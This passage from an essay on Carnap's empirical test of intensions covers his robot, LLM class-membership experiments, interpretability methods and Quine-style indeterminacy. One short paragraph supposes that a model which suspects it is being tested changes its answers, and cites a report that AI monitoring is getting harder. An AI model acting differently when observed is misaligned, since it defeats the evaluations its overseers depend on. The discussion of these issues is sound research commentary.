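| What the question describes | a unicorn | a horse-shaped animal with an antler |
| Answer to expect from Karl | no | no |

If an antlered animal counts as neither a horse nor a unicorn, Karl's "no" fits both dictionaries. His answer counts against "horse or unicorn", as intended, only if the linguist is right about "Horn".

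The linguist can expose this trick by showing Karl a picture of a unicorn's head and asking whether the thing on it is a "Horn". But Karl has to answer about the kind of animal shown, not about the drawing, and no ordinary picture of an animal would show that it had a heart and no kidneys. The linguist has to describe conditions like that in words.

Carnap's answer is in his remark that the investigator works from "tentative results". The linguist can correct an early interpretation when later answers conflict with it. Karl's answers then test the dictionary as a whole, and the linguist keeps an entry if the dictionary containing it accounts for the answers better, or more simply, than its rivals. This explains how the procedure can get started, but it does not rule out a rival dictionary whose odd entries compensate for one another in every answer Karl could give. Quine later argued, with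 a rabbit as his example, that there are such rivals.

The word "possible" causes a further difficulty. Carnap's possible cases are kinds of object that one can describe without self-contradiction, so they include unicorns but not married bachelors. But knowing that "married bachelor" is contradictory is the same as knowing that "no bachelor is married" is analytic. The linguist therefore relies on a notion of analyticity for his own English while he tries to establish one for Karl's German, and Quine doubted both notions. Carnap could reply that the linguist needs no theory of contradiction to ask about unicorns, since everyone grants that a horned horse is possible. That reply works for the two entries for "Pferd", but not for the definition of "analytic", which refers to *all* possible cases.

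### A fox that Karl takes for a dog

The philosopher Roderick Chisholm, in *Perceiving* (1957), objected to Carnap's definition with a case in which Karl mistakes a fox for a dog and answers yes to the question "Hund?". Carnap defined the intension of "Hund" for Karl as the condition an object must meet for Karl to be willing to call it "Hund", and the fox meets that condition. Ambrus (2023), in *Carnap fizikalista hit-elméletei*, a study of Carnap's theories of belief, adds the converse case, in which Karl fails to recognise a dog and the intension therefore excludes it. Carnap had listed a speaker's factual errors among the ordinary uncertainties of fieldwork. But a linguist can discount an error only if what Karl is willing to call "Hund" can differ from what the word applies to, and Carnap's definition makes them the same.

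Chisholm considered determining the intension of Karl's words by how he uses them more often than not. This fails if Karl only ever meets one fox and takes it for a dog, because the fox then does not satisfy the intension of his word "Fuchs" (fox). It also fails if Karl believes in unicorns and the only time he thinks he sees one, he is looking at a horse. The horse would then satisfy the intension of "Einhorn" (unicorn). A defender of Carnap could count possible encounters as well as actual ones, and include only those in which nothing misleads Karl. But that means including only encounters in which his beliefs about the object are true.

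Chisholm thought the obvious repair was to bring in belief. The intension of "Hund" becomes the condition that Karl must *believe* an object meets before he is willing to call it "Hund". Karl believed that the fox was a dog, so the fox is no longer a counterexample. This suited Chisholm, who was defending the nineteenth-century philosopher Franz Brentano's thesis that the vocabulary that suffices for physical things cannot describe states such as belief. A. J. Ayer had tried to explain beliefs by the words that people are disposed to use and what those words designate. His explanation is circular if explaining what words designate requires the notion of belief. Chisholm did not side with the extensionalists, however. He had no doubt that German speakers use "Einhorn" to refer to unicorns, and denied only that one could define this kind of reference in purely behavioural terms.

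Chisholm first criticised Carnap's definition in a short note in 1955, and Carnap replied in the same issue of the journal. Chisholm says Carnap admitted that he had oversimplified and that one should define "designates" in terms of "believes". The reply, *On some concepts of pragmatics* (Carnap 1955), lists belief, intension, utterance and assertion among the basic concepts of a theoretical pragmatics, a general theory of how people use language. Ambrus reports that Carnap regarded belief as a theoretical concept, which cannot be fully defined in terms of stimuli and responses, and that he claimed to have held this view since writing *Meaning and Necessity*.

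The following year, Carnap published an account of scientific theories in which the laws of a theory connect its theoretical terms with one another, and further rules connect some of those terms with observations. Together, the laws and rules only partly fix what the terms mean. On this account, Karl's "yes" supports three hypotheses taken together: that "Hund" means dog, that he believes there is a dog in front of him, and that he is answering honestly. If he walks closer, sees the fox's tail and takes his answer back, the linguist has reason to conclude that his belief was false and keep the translation. Ambrus concludes that Carnap escapes Chisholm's objection, because an investigator may now appeal to Karl's other beliefs as well as his responses.

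This escape weakens Carnap's original position. Under his definition of April 1955, Karl's complete dispositions automatically fixed the intensions of his words. After the exchange with Chisholm, Karl's answers were evidence about two unknowns, what he believes and what he means. A dictionary entry is still a hypothesis that evidence can support or undermine, as the intensionalist thesis requires. But it no longer follows from the definition that all of Karl's possible answers together would single out one combination of beliefs and meanings.

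Karl is less likely to make a mistake like the one about the fox when he answers the unicorn question, because the linguist describes the animal and Karl has nothing to misperceive. But his beliefs can still affect his answer. If he is convinced that any animal with a horn is a sort of goat, whatever its shape, he may refuse to apply "Pferd" to the unicorn. Carnap instructed the linguist to get Karl to consider cases that conflict with the laws he believes in. To check that Karl has set aside his beliefs about animals, the linguist needs to know something about what those beliefs are.

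### Answers that make up Karl's mind

Suppose the linguist presses Karl about creature number 4, which is a little under half hawk, and Karl finally says he supposes it is a "Mensch". He may be reporting what the word already meant to him or giving it a new meaning.

Even if Karl was disposed all along to say yes when asked, his word "Mensch" may not have already covered the creature, though Carnap's definition implies that it did. The owner of a nameless boat may be disposed to say "Albatross" as soon as anyone asks for its name, but the boat has no name until someone asks. Similarly, Karl may be disposed to apply "Mensch" to the creature because of what the word already means to him, or he may be disposed to settle the matter on the spot. He says yes either way, so the linguist cannot tell from his answer which is the case.

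Carnap's description of Karl supports the second explanation, since it says Karl had never felt an urge to decide about such creatures. Carnap's framework allows for such a decision, because he defined intensions for a speaker at a time, and Karl's word may have one intension before the conversation and another after it. The linguist therefore has to accept "undecided" as an answer without pushing for more. He can also ask again in different words, or describe the creatures in a different order. If Karl's verdict on number 4 changes with the wording, number 4 belongs in the zone of vagueness. A steady verdict is weaker evidence than it seems, because Karl may just remember what he decided last time.

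The case of "Pferd" and unicorns is less worrying, because Karl has probably known stories about unicorns since childhood. His habits of speech may well have determined whether he would call a unicorn a "Pferd" before any linguist asked him.

Carnap found a large-scale example of such decisions in the history of chemistry. The oldest chemistry books listed many properties of a substance such as sulphuric acid without indicating which were essential to it, so a reader could not tell from the book alone which statements were analytic for its author. Chemists later chose to define a compound by its molecular formula, and afterwards by the diagram of its molecular structure. Carnap welcomed these choices because he thought clear communication in science required rules of intension as well as of extension. If pressed to say which properties sulphuric acid could lose and still be sulphuric acid,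 a chemist who wrote one of the old books might have had to make such a choice himself. A lexicographer who recorded his answer would have correctly described his usage from then on, but not necessarily his usage in the book.

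## Carnap's robot: questioning a machine or reading its blueprint

A linguist who presses Karl about a creature that is part man and part hawk may change the usage he wants to record. He would avoid this risk if he could work out Karl's answer from the state of Karl's nervous system, without asking him. Carnap thought this possible in theory, but in 1955 physiologists knew far too little about the brain to attempt it. Carnap therefore replaced Karl with a robot near the end of his paper and gave the investigator its blueprint.

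### The robot and its three inputs

Carnap began with the general point that a disposition can be investigated in two ways, which he illustrated with a car. To find out whether a car moving at 10 miles per hour can accelerate at a certain rate, one can drive it and watch, or study the engine and calculate the acceleration from the laws of physics. He called the first method behavioristic, "in a very wide sense", and the second structure analysis. Both establish how the car would respond under a given condition.

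The robot has three inputs:

- Input A is an organ of sight, and the investigator puts an object in front of it.
- Input B takes a description of a kind of object, written in the robot's language as marks or as holes in a card.
- Input C takes a predicate of that language, such as "Q".

Each question combines C with either A or B. The investigator asks whether "Q" applies to the object at A, or to anything that fits the description at B, and the robot affirms, denies or abstains. It abstains if, for example, the object or description gives it too little information. As with Karl, the investigator starts with objects and then moves to descriptions.

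Suppose "Q" is a colour word and the investigator has nine lamps, each emitting light of a single wavelength, from 430 to 510 nanometres in steps of 10. The robot affirms "Q" of the lamps at 460, 470 and 480, abstains at 450 and 490, and denies "Q" of the rest. So the robot stops affirming somewhere between 480 and 490, and starts denying somewhere between 490 and 500. More lamps would narrow these gaps, but the investigator would still be guessing about every wavelength he had not tried, since the robot might make an exception at, say, 473.

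Now suppose the investigator reads the blueprint instead. He finds that when "Q" is at C, the robot measures the wavelength of the light at A, affirms if it is between 455 and 485, and denies if it is below 445 or above 495. These two conditions are the pair of properties, F1 and F2, that Carnap had already used to allow for vagueness. The border of the intension lies somewhere between them. The investigator now knows exactly where the zone of vagueness begins and ends, and that there is no exception at 473.

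For input B, the investigator calculates how the robot would respond to cards written in the words he has interpreted so far. Carnap supposed that the investigator might derive that the robot affirms a new predicate "P" if and only if the description logically implies a condition G1, and denies it if and only if the description implies a condition G2. Suppose G1 is "blue and round" and G2 is "not blue or not round". The robot then affirms "P" for a card that reads "blue, round and horned", denies it for "round and not blue", and abstains for "blue". The abstention does not make "P" vague, because the card leaves out the shape.

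Carnap ranked structure analysis above questioning because structure analysis can give a general answer about a predicate's intension, and in favourable circumstances a complete one. Questioning produces only a finite record of responses, so it cannot reveal all of the robot's dispositions. An investigator could work these out from the blueprint without disturbing the robot. This method still involves some induction, since the investigator relies on the laws of physics and assumes that the builders followed the plan.

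But Carnap used the blueprint only to predict responses. If two robots had different wiring but responded alike to every input, his definition would give their words the same intensions. He saw it as a merit that his concept of intension applied even to a robot, because this showed that the concept was free of the psychological associations that had made linguists suspicious of meaning.

### Iron that is liquid at 60 °F

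The investigator can calculate how the robot would respond to a unicorn at A, even though he could never put one there. His calculation uses the laws that govern the robot's parts and doesn't depend on whether unicorns exist. Carnap noticed that some impossible objects are harder to handle this way.

Iron is solid at 60 °F (about 16 °C). The investigator needs this law, because the robot has iron cogwheels and he has to know that they will not melt. Suppose he now asks what the robot would do if someone put liquid iron at 60 °F in front of A. His premises include these two:

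1. Any iron body at 60 °F is solid.
2. The object at A is a liquid iron body at 60 °F.

The premises contradict each other, and in standard logic every statement follows from a contradiction. The investigator can therefore derive both that the robot affirms the predicate "R" and that it denies it, so the calculation is useless.

The investigator can do the calculation if he uses input B. His second premise is now that the card at B has the robot's phrase for "liquid iron body at 60 °F" on it. This premise is about a card, not a piece of iron, so he can keep the law about iron without contradiction. The robot's deductions don't produce a contradiction either, because they follow purely logically from "y is a liquid iron body at 60 °F" and the law is not among the robot's premises. If the investigator calculates that the robot would conclude "y is R" and affirm, this impossible kind of iron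 belongs to the range of "R".

This solution requires that the robot not use physical laws as premises in its deductions. If its builders had stored the law about iron in its memory and let it reason from that law, the contradiction would reappear inside the robot. Carnap could stipulate that the robot was not built this way. The linguist, however, had to persuade Karl to set aside his beliefs about nature, and a machine that had learned its language and its physics from the same texts would present a similar problem.

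The blueprint doesn't settle what the words in the descriptions mean either. The investigator can calculate that a pattern of holes leads to a yes, but he needs an earlier interpretation to read that pattern as "liquid" or "horned". A perverse dictionary, like the one with the odd entry for "Horn", fits the robot's answers equally well whether he has heard them or calculated them.

### A language model in the robot's place

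In *Carnap's Robot Redux*, Bradley Allen of the University of Amsterdam proposes using a large language model as the robot. The prompt contains a definition of a concept and a description of an individual, both in ordinary language, and the model classifies the individual as falling under the concept or not. A researcher can then compare these classifications with a knowledge base, a database that records facts such as which individuals belong to which classes.

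Carnap's robot receives only a predicate, and the investigator has to discover the condition for applying it, though Allen describes the investigator as giving the robot a definition. In his own method, Allen supplies the condition and looks for the extension. This suits his aim of helping with conceptual engineering, the philosophical project of designing and improving concepts. A philosopher who proposes a new definition can use the model to see what the definition would include. But the method tests a definition against the world and doesn't show what a word already means to the model.

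In *Conceptual engineering using large language models*, Allen reports testing OpenAI's GPT-4 in October 2023 on three definitions of "planet" and three of "woman". For each definition he used 100 entries from Wikidata, a knowledge base maintained by volunteers, which lists half of them as members of the class. He first prompted the model to argue, using only the definition, that the subject of an entry falls under the concept. In a second prompt he included the model's argument and asked it to answer "positive" or "negative".

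For each definition, the model agreed with Wikidata on 96 to 98 of the 100 entries. Allen attributed 12 of the 18 total disagreements to errors in Wikidata. In one case, Wikidata listed a brown dwarf, an object between a planet and a star in mass, as a planet.

One of these scores suggests that the model did not apply the definitions, although the scores look like good evidence that it did. The definition that the International Astronomical Union adopted on 24 August 2006 requires a planet to orbit the Sun, be nearly round, and have cleared the neighbourhood of its orbit. Astronomers know of only eight such bodies. The model accepted 49 of the 50 planets in the Wikidata sample, so around forty of its answers must conflict with the definition as written. When it rejected the brown dwarf, it argued partly that nothing in the description placed the object in orbit around the Sun. The same argument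 would have excluded most of the bodies it accepted.

The model may have relied on what it had already learned about the word "planet", which was also in the prompt. Or it may have taken "the Sun" to mean any planet's own star, a sensible reading of wording that Allen himself calls problematic. The answers fit both explanations, but replacing "planet" with an invented word would help to separate them, because the model could then rely only on the definition.

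Allen's second prompt also removes the robot's option to abstain, one of its three possible answers, by requiring the model to answer "negative" when it lacks enough information. In one case, the model had to judge from a short description whether the Austrian politician Waltraud Klasnic was a woman under the philosopher Sally Haslanger's definition, which refers to bodily features and social subordination. The model concluded that the description did not settle the question. Carnap's robot would have abstained, but the model had to answer "negative", which counted as an error. Without abstentions, a researcher cannot find a zone of vagueness, and Allen suggests that a later version could allow a third answer.

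A larger limitation is that Wikidata records only the actual members of a class. A model that applied "creature with a heart" and "creature with kidneys" perfectly would get the same score for both. Allen acknowledges that his procedure does not yet determine an intension and suggests adding a description of a possible world to the prompt. Carnap's input B already let the investigator describe things that do not exist, but a knowledge base has no right answers for such cases.

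Allen and Groth (2024), in *Evaluating Class Membership Relations in Knowledge Graphs using Large Language Models*, extended the experiment to 39 classes and seven models. The best model, a later version of GPT-4, agreed with Wikidata on 83% of entries and with CaLiGraph, a knowledge base extracted automatically from Wikipedia, on 90%. The weakest agreed with CaLiGraph on only 56%. One of the two researchers examined all 213 disagreements between the best model and the knowledge bases. He attributed 41% to errors in the knowledge bases, 30% to the model's reasoning, and 29% to descriptions that left out relevant facts. Disagreement alone therefore does not show that the model has misapplied the definition. Agreement does not show that a model has applied it correctly either, because the models may have seen the contents of these knowledge bases in training, which Allen and Groth did not investigate.

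### What questioning takes for granted

Questioning works well on Karl partly because he is human. If he calls five horses "Pferd" and refuses the word for a cow, the linguist can expect him to call a sixth horse "Pferd" too. Callegari and Simonsen (2026), in *Rethinking Linguistic Tests for Large Language Models*, object to drawing conclusions about language models from tests that linguists designed for people. Those tests probe competence, the knowledge that underlies a person's use of language, but models acquire language differently and may produce similar behaviour by different means. Callegari and Simonsen do accept tests that measure performance, meaning what a model does with language.

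Carnap can partly answer this objection, because he identified the intension of a robot's word with dispositions to respond and so did not need to assume that the robot and Karl share an underlying competence. But the objection still applies when an investigator infers the answers he has not collected from those he has. The linguist can base this inference about Karl on what he knows about people in general, but he needs some other reason to expect a model's next answer to resemble its last.

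Ian Porada's doctoral thesis, *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding*, contains evidence that this expectation often fails. Two expressions corefer if they stand for the same thing, as "Robert" and "he" do in "Robert woke up at 9 a.m. before he went to school". Porada found that the makers of coreference tests use competing definitions, and that different tests rank the same models differently. The models he studied, including Meta's Llama 3.1 from 2024, did well on the standard tests but often failed when he changed the context slightly, in ways he would expect a person to handle. A high score on such a test may therefore reveal little about how a model handles coreference outside that test.

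An investigator also assumes that a system responds in a test as it would elsewhere. If a model suspects that it is being tested and changes its answers, asking more questions of the same kind will not reveal how it uses its words the rest of the time. Reading the model's written reasoning might expose the suspicion, but according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. Structure analysis could avoid the problem, because an investigator could calculate the model's response to an ordinary request without making the request look like a test.

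### From the weights to a general answer

A language model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, are a more exact blueprint than Carnap could have expected. Anyone who has them can calculate the model's response to any input. But this calculation means running the model, so it yields one response at a time, just as questioning does. Carnap's investigator wanted a statement of the form "the robot affirms 'Q' if and only if the object has F1", which also covers inputs that nobody has tried. To get one for a language model, researchers need a much simpler description of what the weights do, which is what the field of mechanistic interpretability looks for.

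Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, connects interpretability to an older philosophical project. In the 1970s Davidson asked how an interpreter could work out a person's beliefs, desires and meanings from his behaviour. In a 1974 reply, David Lewis let the interpreter use all the physical facts about the person. Chalmers lets the interpreter of an AI system use its algorithm, internal states and history, and relevant facts about its surroundings. He proposes, as a long-term aim, a "thought log" that keeps a running list of the system's goals and judgements. An entry might record that a chess program has the goal of winning and judges that a certain queen move has an 80% chance of achieving it.

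Such a log would remove an unknown that Carnap's structure analysis did not. After the exchange with Chisholm, Karl's answers depended on two unknowns, what he believed and what he meant by his words. If an investigator could establish from Karl's internal state that he believed there was a dog in front of him, only his meaning would remain unknown. But identifying that belief would require a theory of which internal states count as beliefs about dogs, and Chalmers says that nobody has anything close to a complete theory of this kind.

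Some methods assign contents to internal states. One group of researchers trained a network on the board game Othello, then trained a classifier to infer from the network's activity whether a given square held a black or a white piece. When they altered the activity so that the classifier's output changed from black to white, the network's moves changed to suit a white piece. This is fairly strong evidence that the activity represents the square, because it both varies with the state of the board and affects play in the right way. The method is limited, however, because the researchers had to know the true state of the board to train the classifier, and they could look only for facts they had thought of in advance.

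Another method, the sparse autoencoder, does not require researchers to decide beforehand which contents to look for. It is a second network that represents the activity in one layer of a model using a very large number of units, only a few of which are active at once. In 2024 researchers applied one to Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, with 34 million units and around 100 active at a time. One unit responded especially to text about the Golden Gate Bridge and to pictures of it. When the researchers amplified the corresponding activity in the model, it kept talking about the bridge.

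Chalmers points out that other bridges can also activate this unit. One could say that it represents the Golden Gate Bridge and sometimes responds by mistake, or that it represents bridges that look a certain way. This is the dictionary-maker's problem again, with an internal unit in place of the word "Pferd". A researcher who interprets a unit by checking which inputs activate it learns what it responds to within a sample, and many conditions fit any sample. Amplifying the unit adds evidence about what it does in the model, and Chalmers expects a good theory of content to need both kinds of evidence. Even then, knowing which concepts are active is not enough to identify a model's thoughts. If *kill* and *humans* are both active, the model could be representing either "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans".

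Competing explanations of the same network may each succeed. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues trained very small networks on simple logical functions. One was XOR, which is true if exactly one of its two inputs, A and B, is true. There are several ways to compute XOR, such as checking that A or B is true and that they are not both true, or checking that either A is true without B or B is true without A. The researchers asked whether the usual standards of mechanistic interpretability would pick out one algorithm, and one place in the network where it runs. Their example network had two inner layers of three neurons each, small enough for an exhaustive search of its parts.

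They first looked for circuits, parts of the network that compute XOR perfectly on their own. They found 85, and each circuit's neurons could be read as logic gates in 536 consistent ways on average. They then started from two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that matched the intermediate steps. Neurons counted as a match only if changing them affected the output exactly as the corresponding change to the algorithm did. Both algorithms passed this stricter test, with 159 matches in total.

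When Méloux and colleagues widened the network's inner layers from two neurons to five, the median number of rival circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number. The researchers acknowledge that large language models may behave differently from these toy networks, but they think anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale has to show why. They also consider the view that an explanation need only be useful for prediction and control, and so need not be unique.

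Many of these rivals would not have mattered to Carnap. The two ways of computing XOR give the same result in all four cases, so the two formulas have the same range and therefore the same intension in his sense. They differ in intension only in the computer scientist's sense, which concerns the procedure. The rivals matter more when an investigator cannot check every input. Researchers accept a circuit because it matches the full model on a chosen set of inputs, but two circuits that agree on that set may disagree elsewhere. To predict how a large model would apply a word in untried cases, an investigator needs to know which circuit to trust.

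### One blueprint and two dogs

Even if an investigator overcame all these obstacles and could state how the robot would respond to every input, Chisholm's objection about the fox would still apply. If the robot affirms "Hund" for any fox that looks enough like a dog, it may be misapplying a word for dogs or correctly applying a word for dog-shaped animals. The blueprint does not help to decide which, because Carnap's investigator uses it only to find more dispositions of the kind that Chisholm thought insufficient.

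Names raise a different difficulty. Suppose a factory builds two robots to the same blueprint. The owner of the first shows it a dog and teaches it the name "Rex". In another town, the owner of the second does the same with an indistinguishable dog. The robots end up in the same internal state, and each would affirm "Rex" for either dog. Yet we would naturally say that each robot's name refers to the dog it was shown. If so, the name's reference depends on which dog the robot met, and no description of the robot's present internal state includes that fact.

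Externalism is the view that content depends partly on a system's surroundings. Chalmers suggests that an interpreter can add facts about the surroundings to the evidence, though it may not be obvious in advance how to specify them. The interpreter can also settle for what he calls narrow content, which depends only on the internal state. The narrow content of "Rex" might be roughly "the dog that I learned this name from", which is the same for both robots but picks out a different dog for each.

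Researchers disagree about which approach suits language models. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, distinguishes five positions on whether they have semantic understanding, which differ partly over whether internal or external causes would give a model's words their reference. Adding the model's surroundings to the description may not settle what its words refer to either, since one can reinterpret all the words of a language together without changing the truth value of any sentence.

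Carnap avoided the case of the two dogs by limiting the robot's language to predicates for observable properties, and he said only that one could treat other kinds of expression analogously. If "Q" is a colour word, two robots with the same wiring will apply it to the same lamps in either town.

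## Rabbit or rabbit part: interpretations that agree on every sentence

Carnap's linguist could not rule out a dictionary whose odd entries for "Pferd" and "Horn" compensated for each other. In 1960 Quine argued that such dictionaries always exist. Two manuals for translating a language could each fit everything its speakers are disposed to say and still contradict each other. Quine held that there is no fact about meanings for the linguist to discover, which, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* stresses, is different from saying that meanings are hard to find out.

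### What prompts a yes to "Gavagai?"

In *Translation and Meaning*, the second chapter of *Word and Object*, Quine (1960) imagined a linguist among people whose language no outsider has learned. A rabbit runs past, a speaker says "Gavagai", and the linguist writes down "Rabbit" as a first guess. The linguist cannot just rely on what speakers volunteer, because a speaker who sees a rabbit may say only the word for "rabbit", though he would also agree to the word for "animal" if asked. So the linguist asks "Gavagai?" in many situations and notes whether the speaker assents, dissents or does neither.

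The linguist first has to work out which responses mean yes and no. Suppose people answer his questions with "Evet" or "Yok". He repeats their own remarks back to them, and if they usually reply "Evet", he takes it to mean yes. If that guess causes trouble later, he can drop it.

Quine used these responses to define stimulus meaning. The stimulus meaning of "Gavagai", for one speaker at one time, consists of two classes, the stimulations that would prompt him to assent and those that would prompt him to dissent. A visual stimulation is a pattern of light that reaches the eyes over a short period. It prompts assent only if the speaker would say no after some other stimulation and then yes after this one. Without this requirement, anything a speaker saw while agreeing all day that somebody is away tracking a giraffe would count as prompting his assent.

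Stimulus meaning is defined in terms of light, not animals, so a convincing fake rabbit counts as much as a real one. Chisholm's fox is therefore less of a problem for Quine than it was for Carnap. The fox's appearance is part of the stimulus meaning of "Hund" for Karl, but it doesn't follow that the word is true of the fox.

Stimulus meaning can separate phrases that are true of the same things. An old American five-cent coin has the head of an Indian on one side and a buffalo on the other, so "Indian nickel" and "buffalo nickel" are true of the same coins. A novice who saw a trick coin with the head but no buffalo would accept "Indian nickel" and refuse "buffalo nickel". The phrases therefore differ in stimulus meaning for the novice, even if nobody ever makes such a coin. An expert would call the coin a fake and refuse both. Quine noted that Carnap's questions about unicorns and goblins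 can also separate terms that are true of the same things. Quine's linguist, however, judges for himself what the speaker would say about imaginary cases instead of asking the speaker about them.

### What a gavagai is

Even a complete stimulus meaning does not settle what a word is true of. Suppose speakers use "Gavagai" as a one-word sentence to say that a rabbit is there. The term "gavagai" might be true of rabbits, of undetached rabbit parts, or of rabbit stages, which are brief slices of a rabbit's life. Whenever a rabbit is present, so are its parts and its current stage, and the same stimulations prompt the speaker's assent on each interpretation. The word could even be a name for the single scattered object that all rabbits make up. The use of a word as a sentence leaves its extension as a term open, a point Quine said Carnap had missed.

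Pointing doesn't help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at a part and a stage of it. Asking about sameness doesn't settle the question either. Suppose the linguist points first at a rabbit's ear and then at its foot, and asks whether this is the same gavagai as that. A yes seems to rule out parts, since the ear and the foot are different parts. But he has to ask in the local language, so he needs a translation of "is the same as". If he translates the local phrase as "belongs to the same animal as", a yes is also consistent with "gavagai" meaning a rabbit part. He can adjust his translations of the words for "one" and "two" in the same way, so that two gavagais are parts of two different rabbits.

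Quine sketched these adjustments but did not write out a complete second dictionary, so we may doubt that they would work for a whole language. Logicians have another way of building rival interpretations, and they can prove that it works.

### A permutation of three objects

Suppose a world contains only the dog Rex, Mount Everest and the Moon, and a small language has a name for each of them, the predicates "is a dog" and "is a mountain", and the relational predicate "is bigger than". A permutation maps each object to one object, so that every object is mapped to exactly once. One permutation maps Rex to Everest, Everest to the Moon, and the Moon to Rex. We can use it to reinterpret the language. A name now refers to whatever its old referent maps to, and a predicate applies to whatever the members of its old extension map to.

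| Expression | Ordinary interpretation | Permuted interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| "Rex" | Rex | Everest |
| "Everest" | Everest | the Moon |
| "the Moon" | the Moon | Rex |
| "is a dog" | Rex | Everest |
| "is a mountain" | Everest | the Moon |
| "is bigger than" | Everest and Rex; the Moon and Rex; the Moon and Everest | the Moon and Everest; Rex and Everest; Rex and the Moon |

"Rex is a dog" is still true, because "Rex" now refers to Everest and "is a dog" now applies to Everest. "Everest is a dog" is still false, because "Everest" now refers to the Moon, which is not in the new extension of "is a dog". "The Moon is bigger than Everest" is still true, because it is now about Rex and the Moon, in that order, and that pair is in the last row.

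To prove this in general, let π(x) be the object that x goes to. On the new interpretation, "a is P" is true if π(old referent of "a") is one of the objects that the old extension of "P" went to. Since π never sends two objects to the same place, this happens exactly when the old referent was in the old extension. The same reasoning covers relational predicates. Sentences formed with "not", "and" and "or" keep their truth values because their parts do. Sentences formed with "something" and "everything" also keep theirs, because every object is π(x) for some x, and π(x) meets a condition on the new interpretation exactly when x met it on the old one.

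Three objects have six permutations, including the one that moves nothing, so the language has at least six interpretations that agree on every sentence. Ten objects have 3,628,800 permutations. The phrase "is the same as" needs no adjustment, because π sends any pair consisting of an object and itself to a pair of the same kind.

*The price of inscrutability* (Williams 2007) treats this as an argument for extreme inscrutability of reference, the view that there is no fact of the matter whether "London" refers to London or to Sydney. Quine's rabbit example supports only a moderate version, in which each word has a few closely related candidate referents. Almost every objection affects the two versions differently.

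### Cats, cherries and possible cases

Carnap's questions about possible cases can show in which cases each sentence is true, not only whether it is actually true. But we can apply the permutation in every case, using the same π if the same three objects exist in all of them. In a case where Rex is a cat, for example, the ordinary extension of "is a dog" is empty, so the permuted extension is empty too, and "Rex is a dog" is false on both interpretations. Every sentence is true in the same cases on both interpretations, though the permutation gives the names and predicates new intensions.

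The questions still distinguish "horse" from "horse or unicorn", but they cannot distinguish either entry from a permuted version of itself. The linguist cannot rule out the permuted interpretation by pointing at Rex and saying "that is a dog", because under that interpretation "that" can refer to Everest whenever somebody points at Rex.

Hilary Putnam made this argument famous in 1981 with the sentence "A cat is on a mat". Abbott and Hauser (1995), in *Realism, model theory, and linguistic semantics*, summarise his example, which invents the words "cat\*" and "mat\*". In cases where a cat is on a mat and a cherry is on a tree, "cat\*" applies to cherries and "mat\*" to trees. In cases where a cat is on a mat but no cherry is on a tree, "cat\*" applies to cats and "mat\*" to mats. In the remaining cases no cat is on a mat, and Putnam chose extensions that make "A cat\* is on a mat\*" false.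 The new sentence is therefore true in exactly the same cases as the old one. The actual world has cats on mats and cherries on trees, so "cat\*" applies to cherries. Putnam also proved that one can reinterpret a whole language this way.

The philosopher Vann McGee objected in 2005 that different objects exist in different cases. If Everest does not exist in some case where Rex does, the permuted name "Rex" refers to something that doesn't exist in that case. Using a different permutation in each case avoids this, but then "Rex" refers to different things in different cases, and most philosophers think that an ordinary name refers to the same object in every case. Williams answers that their evidence for this consists of judgements about sentences such as "Aristotle could have died at birth", and the permuted interpretation preserves those judgements. The answer is fair, but it relies heavily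 on a premise that Williams states separately, that an interpretation only has to get whole sentences right.

### What the rules leave open about "not" and "or"

The permutation proof assumed the ordinary meanings of "not", "and" and "or". Quine thought a linguist could identify these words by assent and dissent. A word for "not", for example, turns short sentences people accept into sentences they reject, and the reverse. Another suggestion is that people mean "not" and "or" by certain words if they reason with them according to the classical rules of inference. Carnap showed in *Formalization of Logic* (1943) that these rules alone are not enough to fix the words' meanings.

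A valuation assigns "true" or "false" to every sentence, and it fits the rules if they never lead from true sentences to a false one. Let D be the valuation that makes tautologies true and all other sentences false, where a tautology is a sentence that is true on every line of an ordinary truth table. This amounts to reading "true" as "provable by logic alone". Only tautologies follow from tautologies, so D fits the rules. Neither "it is raining" nor "it is not raining" is a tautology, so D makes both false, but it makes "it is raining or it is not raining" true. On D, then, the negation of a false sentence can also be false, and an "or" sentence can be true when both its parts are false.

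Quine's test would expose a speaker who followed D, because the speaker would reject both "it is raining" and its negation. The test records rejections, whereas a list of valid inferences shows only what follows from what.

Carnap found another kind of deviant valuation, which makes every sentence true, including negations. Constantin Brîncuș, in *Carnap's Writings on Semantics*, explains how Carnap excluded both kinds by adding two unusual rules. The first allows a step from "A or B" to a list of A and B, understood to mean that at least one of them is true. The second forbids making all sentences true at once. Church complained in a review that such rules were "a concealed use of semantics". The complaint has force, because a reader who understands that at least one item on the list is true already understands "or".

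Bonnay and Westerståhl (2016), in *Compositionality Solves Carnap's Problem*, state the semantic assumptions openly instead. They assume that the language has at least one false sentence, and that it is compositional: the value of a complex expression depends only on the values of its immediate parts and how they are combined. D breaks the second condition. It makes both "it is raining" and "it is raining and it is not raining" false, but the negation of the first is false and the negation of the second is true. With the two assumptions in place, the ordinary meanings follow:

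1. If A and "not A" were both true, every sentence would follow from them and be true. Some sentence is false, so the negation of a truth is false.
2. "A and not A" is false for the same reason, and its negation is a theorem, so that negation is true. By compositionality, the negation of every other falsehood is true as well.
3. If A and B are both false, "A or B" has the same value as "A or A". "A or A" entails A, so both are false. The usual rules already make "A or B" true in the other cases.

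The rules by themselves fix the meaning of "and", but not of "everything". They allow "everything" to mean "everything in a certain group", as long as the group includes every object with a name and anything the language's function symbols yield when applied to its members. Bonnay and Westerståhl exclude this reading by requiring that the meaning of a logical word stay the same under every permutation of the objects.

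Permutation thus helps to fix the interpretation of "everything", even though it leaves the interpretations of "Rex" and "dog" undetermined. Logical words are the ones whose interpretation a permutation does not change. Compositionality can't also fix the interpretation of names and predicates, because the permuted interpretation of "Rex is a dog" is just as compositional as the ordinary one. Bonnay and Westerståhl don't expect it to, because they think the extension of a word like "red" depends on how the world is, and not only on the word's role in reasoning.

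### White rabbits with brown feet

Gareth Evans argued in *Identity and Predication* (1975) that a linguist can learn more by testing words in combination. Suppose the speakers also have a word for "white". They assent to "white gavagai" when they see a white rabbit, but not when they see a brown rabbit with one white foot. If "gavagai" were true of undetached rabbit parts, the white foot would be a white gavagai, and they should have assented in both cases.

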